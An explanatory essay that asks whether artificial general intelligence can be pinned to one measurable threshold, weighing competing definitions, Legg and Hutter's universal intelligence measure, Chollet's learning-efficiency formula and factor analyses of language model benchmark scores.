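# Can artificial general intelligence be defined by a single measurable threshold?

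## What is being claimed when someone says AI has reached AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can handle a wide range of intellectual work about as well as a person, unlike AI that does one job, such as playing chess. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the model might mark the arrival of AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). That month, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Neither man named a test that would establish whether AI had reached AGI.

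Such a test would need an AGI threshold, meaning a stated level of some quantity at or above which a system counts as artificial general intelligence. Whether anyone can set one depends first on what "AGI" means, and people have used the term to mean different things since its earliest uses.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "AGI" is in a paper about war, Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can take a person's place in almost any phase of industrial or military operations, from managing a mine to planning a battle. The systems need not resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as they can replace one. Gubrud also doubted that machines would ever exactly match people, and expected them to evolve through "varied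 and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence".

The phrase spread by another route. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI". He thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-authored, gives 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's work.

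The book described systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems their builders did not anticipate. This description does not compare systems with people or set a level they must reach. Goertzel still holds that view: "The human level is an arbitrary point," he told Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*.

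Musser's article describes how the meaning of AGI has since changed. Many people now use the term for superhuman intelligence, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google distinguishes how general a system is from how capable it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. He and Peter Norvig argued as early as 2023 that AGI had already arrived.

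### Four definitions in use

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". This is probably the best-known definition, and it is about jobs. The company still describes its mission in terms of AGI, but its chief executive did not define the term when he restated that mission in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026).

A definition by cognitive parity compares a system with a person's mind instead. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define an AGI as an AI at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. They test ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage. They state that they do not measure specialised professional know-how and that their score does not directly predict automation.

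François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it has not met before, as Aguilera Briones (2026) explains in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. On this view, skill alone proves little, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, similarly says in Musser's article that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet.

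Other people reserve the term for AI that has had a large economic effect. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate what AI can technically do from its deployment and from the transformation of society. Forecasts for these can differ by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour, which also requires firms to adopt the machines, was 2116. Definitions do not explain all the disagreement about timing, because Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

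A system could meet some of the four definitions of AGI but not others. Suppose one outperforms people at most paid work, including manual work through robots, without supervision. But it cannot retain anything new from one day to the next, so its maker has to retrain it on millions of worked examples whenever a job changes. It went on sale last week, and hardly any firms have bought it.

| Definition | What it counts | Does the system qualify? |
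|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Paid work at which the system outperforms people | Yes |
| Cognitive parity (Hendrycks and colleagues) | The mental abilities of a well-educated adult | No: it cannot store new long-term memories |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | Experience needed to acquire a new skill | No: it needs millions of examples per change |
| Large economic effect | Changes in output and employment | Not yet: hardly anyone uses it |

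More testing would not resolve the conflict, because everyone in the example already agrees about what the system can do. Sales alone could change the last verdict without any change to the system.

The definitions also cannot be ranked from lenient to strict. A different system might match an educated adult in all ten abilities in Hendrycks's definition and still not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, because an educated adult does not outperform surgeons, electricians and tax lawyers at their own work.

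Aguilera Briones reaches the same conclusion about real systems. The preprint examines the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held when AGI was defined by task performance and failed when it was defined by psychological profile or learning efficiency. Under an economic definition, the claim was undecided because evidence that AI had replaced labour was lacking. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so this is a worked illustration, and other assessors might score differently. The scores do not affect the main point, which is that a system's task performance, psychological profile and learning efficiency are different quantities, and a measurement of one is not a rough estimate of another.

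### The parts of a threshold claim

Anyone who says that a system has crossed an AGI threshold relies on a concept of AGI, a measurable quantity, a cut-off on that quantity, and a reason for thinking that the quantity tracks the concept.

Hendrycks and colleagues supply all four. Their concept is the mind of a well-educated adult. Their quantity is an "AGI Score", to which each of the ten abilities contributes up to ten percentage points, and their cut-off is 100%. Their reason is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on more than a century of statistical work on test results. If the theory is right about what makes up general intelligence in people, a machine that passes tests of every ability in it has a good claim to general intelligence too. They score OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and its successor GPT-5 at 57%.

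A critic can accept three of the parts and reject the fourth. Someone might trust the 57% but see no reason to require more than 95%. Someone else might accept the theory for people but doubt that it applies to machines. Burnell and colleagues, who also start from human cognition, think it likely that some aspects of it are irrelevant to artificial systems and that these systems have processes people lack.

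OpenAI's charter is less complete. It has a concept and, in the word "most", something like a cut-off, but OpenAI does not specify what to measure. Suppose a system outperforms people in 60% of occupations, and those occupations pay 45% of all wages. The system meets the definition if we count occupations but not if we count wages. Aguilera Briones lists further gaps of this sort: how good the work must be, how much supervision is allowed, how much the work may cost and how long it may take.

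A threshold claim normally uses a scalar, meaning a single number. Because nobody can measure general intelligence directly, that number has to be a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. The most common proxy in AI is the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the benchmark GSM8K as an example. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning through school word problems, and an answer scores only if it exactly matches the correct one. The AGI Score is a composite index, a single number made by rescaling, weighting and combining several measurements.

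How well a proxy works depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it measures what people say it measures. If a test of "intelligence" has high validity, a model that does well on it is in some sense intelligent, but if validity is low, the score may be irrelevant or misleading. Low validity can have mundane causes. Exams that ban calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is weak evidence of how it handles larger numbers. Some benchmarks require answers in a strict format, and a model may get the format wrong despite having the ability being tested. A model may also have seen the answers during training, which Burnell and colleagues count among the main sources of uncertainty in any cognitive test of AI.

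In a study by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argue that it is, so these figures describe reporting habits more than the quality of the tests. But anyone who uses a benchmark score as the threshold for AGI has to argue that the benchmark is valid, because otherwise there is no reason to read a high score as general intelligence.

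### What a number can express

Even when a measure is valid, its numbers may support fewer statements than they appear to. In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by what one can meaningfully say with them, and three of his types matter here.

Places in a race form an ordinal scale, which shows only order. If Ana came first, Ben second and Cal third, Ana may have beaten Ben by a hundredth of a second while Ben beat Cal by a minute. The organisers could relabel the places as 1, 5 and 40 without losing any information.

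Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which differences have meaning too. The rise from 10 °C to 20 °C equals the rise from 20 °C to 30 °C. Yet 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because zero is just the point where water freezes. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, so one is no longer double the other. Replacing every value *x* on an interval scale with *ax* + *b*, for any positive *a*, preserves every comparison of differences.

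Kilograms form a ratio scale. Zero means no mass, so 20 kg is twice 10 kg, and it is still twice as much in pounds. The only change that preserves these ratios is multiplying every value by the same positive number.

An AGI threshold only requires ranking systems as above or below it. Changing the scores without changing the order of the systems and the threshold doesn't change which systems count as AGI. Claims about distance from the threshold require more. Hendrycks and colleagues write that their scores quantify "both rapid progress and the substantial gap remaining". GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, a gain of 30 of the 73 points between GPT-4 and the 100% cut-off. Concluding that GPT-5 had covered two-fifths of the distance to AGI would require an interval scale, on which a point near the bottom represents as much ability as a point near the top. Calling GPT-5 twice as generally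 intelligent as GPT-4 would require a ratio scale, on which zero means no general intelligence.

Percentage scores are easy to misread as ratios of ability. On a 100-question test, a score of 80% means twice as many correct answers as 40%, but whether it shows twice the ability depends on the questions. The last twenty may be harder than all the others together.

### Why people want a single line

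Despite these difficulties, a single threshold would be useful. A forecast that AGI will arrive by a given date can be judged right or wrong only if there is a definite event to check for. Contracts need a trigger, and *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) notes that an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used AGI as one. Lawmakers who want to place duties on AGI developers must be able to say which systems the rule covers.

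These users do not all need the same threshold. Aguilera Briones points out that a measure with a clear trend suits forecasting, whereas a rule meant to prevent danger should take effect early, even if that means some false alarms. A contract needs a threshold that independent assessors can check and that neither party can move after seeing the results. A false alarm that makes a regulator unnecessarily cautious for a few months could, in a contract, transfer valuable rights too soon.

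## Can general intelligence be defined as one number in principle?

A score on any fixed set of tests is open to the objection that different tests would have given a different result. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid this objection with a formula that covers every task a computer could set. It assigns a single number to any agent, whether a fly, a person or a program. Anyone who accepted the formula would only need to choose a cut-off score to define AGI.

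### A score over every computable task

Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI a few years earlier, began with experts' definitions of intelligence. They condensed these into one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed each part mathematically.

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses the number of heads, earning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The best strategy is always to guess one head, which comes up half the time. Rewards replace instructions, much as a researcher uses food to guide a rat because the task can't be explained to it.

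The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) stands for the agent and Υ (upsilon) for its universal intelligence.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The letter μ (mu) stands for any one of them.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, a number from 0 to 1.
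- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long irregular string has high complexity because no short program will print it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
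- Σ (sigma) means that we add up the weighted results.

The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. An agent that bets on simple patterns does better on average under these weights.

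The formula ranks some agents as we might hope. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess has a tiny weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward scores higher, because it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and always picks the action with the highest expected reward, scores highest. An agent's score does not depend on how others perform, unlike an IQ, which compares a person with other people.

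Legg and Hutter could not say where a person would fall on this scale. They thought the human brain might be too specialised to score much higher than some learning algorithms. So even if we accept this measure, it does not give us a cut-off for human-level intelligence.

### Nobody can compute the score

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. To be certain that a program is the shortest one that outputs a given string, we would have to rule out all shorter programs, and there is no general way to tell whether some of those will ever finish running.

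Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not also have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice people run statistical tests. If we defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could build a sequence with a hidden pattern that passed them all, and we would have to call it random.

They also suggest estimating the score by generating random programs, treating each one as an environment, and weighting the agent's results by the program's length. Legg and Joel Veness later did this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and the theoretical model behaved as they expected.

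This is a good reply to the charge that the definition is meaningless, but it is less helpful to someone who needs a threshold. Legg and Hutter propose replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. But the substitute weights environments differently, so strictly it defines another quantity, and a system near the threshold could pass under only one of the two definitions.

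### The score depends on a choice of machine

The length of a program depends on its programming language. A program that describes chess is very short in a language with a built-in command for chess. Kolmogorov complexity therefore requires a reference machine, an idealised computer that fixes the language.

The choice of machine matters in the intelligence formula, though it hardly matters for many other purposes. One machine can run a translator for another, so switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program. Those bits are negligible when we measure the complexity of a very long string, but in the intelligence formula ten extra bits divide a weight by about 1,000.

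Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of weights can distort the score. They describe an environment in which an agent's first move earns it either the maximum reward forever or nothing forever, and they give this environment 99.9% of the total weight. An agent that opens with the right move then scores above 0.999 even if it is useless in every other environment, while one that opens with the wrong move scores below 0.001 even if it excels in all the others.

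Any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can score as close to the maximum as we like if we choose the right reference machine. AIXI, the best possible agent under one reference machine, scores close to zero under another. Hutter, who co-invented the measure, and Leike conclude that it is "entirely subjective".

Defenders can answer that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines in some of their proofs unnatural. In 2007, Legg and Hutter had already proposed allowing only simple machines, and they expected highly intelligent agents to score similarly on all of these. The evidence for this is limited. Legg and Veness tried one simple machine and found that minor modifications to it changed the results little.

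No one has defined "natural" either. One attempt was to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but no unique, stable weighting of this kind exists. We could insist on machines that need only a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then we have to choose the standard. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI can overcome bad starting assumptions if it explores more. That improves the agent but doesn't change the weights in the score.

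Even with a natural machine, the score would not match what most people mean by AGI. As *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in environments at or below 100 bits almost completely determines the score. A realistic description of a hospital ward or a tax dispute would surely take far more than 100 bits. A high score would show that an agent learns simple patterns well, but it would be little evidence of whether the agent could work on a ward or handle a tax dispute.

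### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

Some critics reject the idea of defining general intelligence as one number because they think no agent could be good at everything. They often appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, which computer scientists proved in the 1990s. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain a well-known version about programs that learn to sort examples into two classes. Every such program gets exactly 50% of unseen examples right when its results are averaged over all possible ways of labelling the examples.

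Suppose a learner has seen a thousand photographs labelled "yes" or "no" and must label two more. The correct labels could be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. The theorem assumes that all four are equally likely, whatever the first thousand labels were. If the learner guesses yes-yes, it gets two, one, one or none right, an average of one out of two. Every other guess has the same average, so the thousand examples don't help.

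Real data are full of patterns, which would almost never occur if every labelling were equally likely. At most two in a million random strings can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Goldblum and colleagues found that very different fields share some of the same structure. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts into images, and gave them to neural networks designed for image recognition. The networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones. The language model GPT-3 favoured simple number sequences over complex ones, and so did similar networks before any training.

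Legg and Hutter answer the objection similarly, by pointing out that their formula does not share the theorems' assumption of equal weights for all problems. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Samuel Rathmanner and Hutter call that assumption absurd for any real situation.

Some no-free-lunch results do not average over problems. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) presents several for learners that try to find patterns in a stream of 0s and 1s. It concludes from no-free-lunch theorems as a whole that no general-purpose approach to learning can be optimal. But a learner could meet an AGI threshold without being optimal, as long as it is good enough at the tasks that count.

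Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, restate the objection in terms of resources. An agent that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so they reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible. They are right that no finite agent could do well at every computable task, but a high score under that definition doesn't require this, because simple tasks carry most of the weight. The energy argument also leaves out how much tasks have in common. Someone who learns arithmetic, for example, can use it in accounting, carpentry and cooking.

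Yann LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, had argued more bluntly in December 2025 that people only seem general to themselves, and gave our weakness at chess as an example, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems with the time and memory they actually have.

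Both claims can be true. People may be able to solve only a tiny fraction of all conceivable problems and still solve a large share of the problems that come up in human life. Anyone who sets a threshold therefore has to decide which problems count and how much weight to give each one.

### How weights can decide who qualifies

Suppose there are only two kinds of task. System A scores 0.9 on the first and 0.3 on the second. System B scores 0.6 on both. The cut-off is a weighted average score of 0.65.

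| System | First task | Second task | Average with weights 70/30 | Average with weights 40/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With weights of 70/30, A crosses the threshold and outranks B. With weights of 40/60, the same two systems both fall short of the threshold, and B outranks A. A crosses the threshold whenever the first task has a weight of at least about 58%.

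If the first task is writing software and the second is caring for patients, a software company could justify giving more weight to the first, and a hospital to the second.

Some results do not depend on the weights. A system that scored 0.7 on both tasks would pass under any weighting, and B fails under any weighting. But the weights can determine whether an uneven system like A passes. Legg and Hutter's formula requires weights for infinitely many environments, and the choice of reference machine sets them.

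### Is AGI undefined until someone fixes the tasks?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues formally that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until we specify a family of tasks, a distribution for how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power, memory and time. A system then counts as AGI if it meets nine conditions, which include succeeding at a large share of the tasks, learning new ones with limited practice, and coping with small changes to the tasks.

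One of Majumdar's simplest proofs uses a task that the system does well and a task that it does badly. The system can qualify as AGI if only the first task ever comes up, but not if only the second does. Majumdar concludes that a forecast of when AGI will arrive is meaningless unless the forecaster names the tasks.

This part of the argument is convincing, but people can meet the requirement it describes. The parties to a contract could write down a set of tasks, their frequencies, a scoring rule and a spending limit. That would give them a well-defined threshold, although other people might dislike their choices.

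Majumdar also argues that such a threshold would be fragile, because an "arbitrarily small" change in the mix of tasks can make a qualifying system fail. His proof shows something weaker. If the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks, the proof requires shifting more than 5% of the weight onto a task that the system fails. A smaller shift can be enough for a system close to the limit, such as just over 1% for one that fails 4% of the time, but a system with a comfortable margin can withstand small shifts.

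His most dramatic result is that no computable procedure can certify AGI. It relies on Rice's theorem, a classic result about properties of what computer programs do. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can examine the code of every possible program and always decide correctly whether the program has that property.

The proof has a gap. Rice's theorem covers programs with no limit on their running time, including programs that never stop. Majumdar's agents have to stay within a budget, so a tester can run one until its time is up and record what it did. If the list of tasks is finite, the tester can run the agent on every task. Exact certification over an infinite range of tasks may still be impossible, but that would need another proof.

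Even if the theorem applied, it would only rule out a procedure that is never wrong about any agent. Testers could still collect good evidence about a particular agent. Suppose the definition requires success on 90% of tasks from an agreed distribution. A tester draws 1,000 tasks at random, and the system succeeds on 940. If its true success rate were only 90%, a result this good would occur less than once in 10,000 such tests. This doesn't prove that the system qualifies, but most people would accept it as sufficient evidence.

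Another of Majumdar's theorems supports this use of samples by putting an upper limit on the expected gap between an agent's average score on sampled tasks and its true average. Other things being equal, using four times as many tasks halves this limit. The limit rises as the agent picks up more information about the particular tasks in the sample, so testers should keep those tasks secret.

He proves that no finite set of observations can settle the question for every possible distribution of tasks, but a tester who has agreed on one distribution in advance does not have to consider the others.

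In practice, sampling can also miss rare failures. If a system fails disastrously on one task in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random tasks will miss the problem about 90% of the time. This matters a great deal for a claim about safety, though it may not for a claim about average ability.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

All the numbers discussed so far measure how well a system performs. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as efficient learning and expresses that definition as a formula. The formula counts both built-in knowledge and training data, because a developer can use either to raise a system's skill.

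Simplified, each task contributes this amount to a system's intelligence:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Skill is the level of performance that counts as solving the task, and value is how much we care about solving it. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is high when the system's built-in knowledge and the simplest program that handles the training examples leave out much of what a solution needs. Priors are the part of the solution that the system has before training, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Chollet weights the possible courses of training by their probability and then averages over the tasks.

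Two systems might reach the same skill at a new game after different amounts of experience. If value and skill are both 1, generalisation difficulty is 0.8 and priors are 0.1, a system that needs 0.3 units of experience scores 0.8 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 2, while one that needs 0.7 scores 0.8 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 1. The two would tie on a test of skill alone. If a developer had built the solution into a third system, its generalisation difficulty would be close to zero, and so would its score, however well it played.

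Intelligence may involve more than efficient learning. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. This matters for an AGI threshold because a system could learn very efficiently and still be able to do very little when it is tested.

Chollet acknowledges that the formula also leaves many choices open. He thinks the value of each task and the level of skill that counts as solving it are subjective. He rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale and recommends measuring intelligence over the range of tasks that matter to people, because it is the only range we can meaningfully assess. Goldfeder and colleagues object that an ability limited to human tasks is not truly general. Their objection is to the word "general", and it doesn't stop anyone from calculating a score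 over those tasks. In Chollet's view, general intelligence is a matter of degree, but researchers can still aim for a well-defined threshold within a chosen range of tasks.

Chollet measures priors, experience and generalisation difficulty by the lengths of shortest programs, so his formula also can't be computed exactly, and its results can vary with the programming language, or reference machine, used. The ARC-AGI puzzles, which grew out of his definition, are a practical substitute for the formula.

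For a fair comparison with people, Chollet also wants tests to assume no starting knowledge beyond what humans are born with. He lists basic ideas about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and geometry, but says that psychologists have not settled the exact list. Teaching matters too, since the same system learns more efficiently from a better sequence of lessons.

Finally, someone has to decide what kind of efficiency to measure. Chollet's formula counts information, but he notes that computing power, time, energy or risk might matter more in some settings. Suppose one system masters a task from ten examples after a month of computing, while another needs a thousand examples but only a minute of computing. The first is the better learner if examples are scarce, and the second is better if computing time is limited.

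## Do benchmark scores reflect one underlying ability?

The choice of weights would matter much less if the systems that were best at one kind of task were also best at every other kind, because any set of weights would then rank them in the same order. Real systems could come close to this if a single underlying ability explained most of their results. Psychologists have studied a similar possibility in people for more than a century.

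### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to have a good memory and to be quick at spatial puzzles. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means two scores have no linear relationship and 1 means one score can be calculated exactly from the other.

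Factor analysis summarises such correlations using a small number of hidden variables, or factors, that could produce them. Each test has a loading on each factor, which measures how closely the two are linked. A factor on which all the tests have substantial loadings is called a general factor. The general factor in human test scores, which psychologists call *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in those scores.

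That percentage mostly reflects how strongly the tests correlate. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, called the first component. With ten tests, the first component would capture 55% of the variation if every pair of tests correlated at 0.5, and 10% if none correlated.

A general factor such as *g* describes how the members of a population differ, so an ability that everyone has to the same degree cannot contribute to it. Nearly every adult can recognise a chair, so a test of chair recognition would have no effect on *g*, although a robot that failed it would lack an important ability.

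A general factor in test scores need not correspond to any mechanism inside a person. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single mental capacity that would cause it. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that every test draws on many small mental processes, and that scores correlate because tests share some of these processes. Another theory is that abilities help one another develop. For example, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading then teaches more words.

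*Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the pattern found across people also holds within each person. In the study, 101 young adults did nine tasks of speed and memory on about 100 days over six months, which gave enough data to calculate separate correlations for each person from their good and bad days. The general factor was much weaker within people than between them, and the pattern of correlations varied from one person to the next. One reason for such a difference is that some causes, such as genes, vary between people but stay the same from day to day.

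Ilić and Gignac point out that people in AI usually use "general intelligence" to mean a level that a system reaches, whereas psychologists find *g* among people with low scores as well as high ones. A general factor among AI models would therefore show that one number reasonably summarizes how those models differ, not that any of them is AGI.

### The general factor in language models

Until about 2023 there were too few capable language models for this kind of analysis. One of the first attempts, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors.

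Ilić and Gignac had far more data. They downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Scores on all 12 tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, well above the figure for people. This may be partly because the tests were long, with a median of 300 questions, and models do not get tired or distracted. The average correlation was 0.63 on the six shortest tests. The tests were also fairly similar, and none measured spatial ability.

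The researchers named their factor "artificial general ability" because they were not sure it was intelligence. A model might score well because it absorbed a lot of knowledge in training, much as an exam result partly reflects schooling.

Four analyses from 2026 also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used published scores on ten common benchmarks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of thousands of openly available models on sets of multiple-choice puzzles. Krakauer collected results for 39 major models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had scores on all five main tests. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used the newest data, from a July 2026 leaderboard. Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks that require software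 tools.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation in the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variation |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% of shared variation |

These percentages are not strictly comparable. Kearns and Zhu divide by the variation the tests have in common, while the others divide by all the variation in the scores. Zhu's figure comes from an analysis with three factors, because with one factor the share would be 100% by definition. Zhu also counts the same model at two settings of reasoning effort as two models.

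The number of factors is less certain than the dominance of the first. Parallel analysis, a common rule, keeps a factor only if it is larger than the factors in random data of the same size. By this rule, Zhu's data contain one factor and Kearns's contain five. Zhu notes that Maimon and colleagues used a different rule and found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

Some of the variation outside the first factor has a recognisable source. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, gives an example in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first component captured about half of the variation, perhaps less than in other studies because the benchmarks were more varied. The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps using software, but poor at vision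 and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch filled in many missing scores from similar models, so this pattern is tentative, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding.

Zhu tested how much a single number leaves out. For each of the four work-related benchmarks, Zhu predicted models' scores from their results on the other eleven. A simple average of those results explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. When Zhu used methods based on decision trees, the average did better than the three factors, but these methods made worse predictions overall.

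One number therefore accounts for most of the differences between these models, but it can still differ noticeably from a particular model's score on a particular benchmark. The typical error of the simple average was almost half a standard deviation, roughly the distance from the middle of the group to the edge of the top third. An error of that size may be tolerable in a ranking, but it could change whether a system close to an AGI threshold is judged to have passed it.

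### Do newer models simply improve at everything?

Suppose we test children aged 6 to 16 on spelling and the long jump. The scores will correlate strongly, because older children are better at both. Among ten-year-olds alone the correlation might disappear.

Language models could produce a general factor in the same way. Newer models tend to be larger and have better training data, so scores on almost any two tests will correlate in a sample that spans early and recent models. Epoch AI warns of this in its own data, where the median correlation between models' rankings on different benchmarks is 0.73. For one measure, the results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), two models that would rank in the same order on almost any test.

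Researchers can check this explanation by removing the trend. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each test's scores over time and kept only how far each model scored above or below it. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment and the share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the size of that change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When Kearns removed the effect of model size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a neural network), the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

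The shared trend seems to explain only part of the general factor. The remaining correlation in Kearns's data is about as strong as the correlation between mental tests in people.

Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is a stand-in for model size. When he included size and allowed for scores rising along an S-shaped curve, two large factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variation. However, he got almost the same result, 41% and 37%, when he allowed for the curve but left size out. Allowing for the curve, rather than including size, therefore seems to have split the factor.

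Even if size explained the factor, the factor could still be real, because size might give larger networks a more general ability that helps them on many tasks. Ilić and Gignac compare this to animals and people, in whom denser and better-connected neurons are associated with higher mental ability. Release date is ambiguous in the same way, as Zhu acknowledges. Later models have better algorithms and data, so removing the effect of date also removes real progress.

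Krakauer suggests that the general factor is weakening. On four tests, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, arrived in the later period. But the first group had eight models and the second only four, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a change. Zhu's larger and more recent sample still has one dominant factor.

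Krakauer also finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative once he removes the general factor, which he interprets as hidden specialisation. Much of this result would follow from the arithmetic alone. If five tests contribute equally to the first component, the remainders for each model must add up to zero, so a model that scores above expectation on one test must score below it on at least one other. The average remaining correlation would be about −0.25 even without any specialisation, and Krakauer's figure is −0.24. The pairs of tests that stay positively correlated, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science, are better evidence of specialisation.

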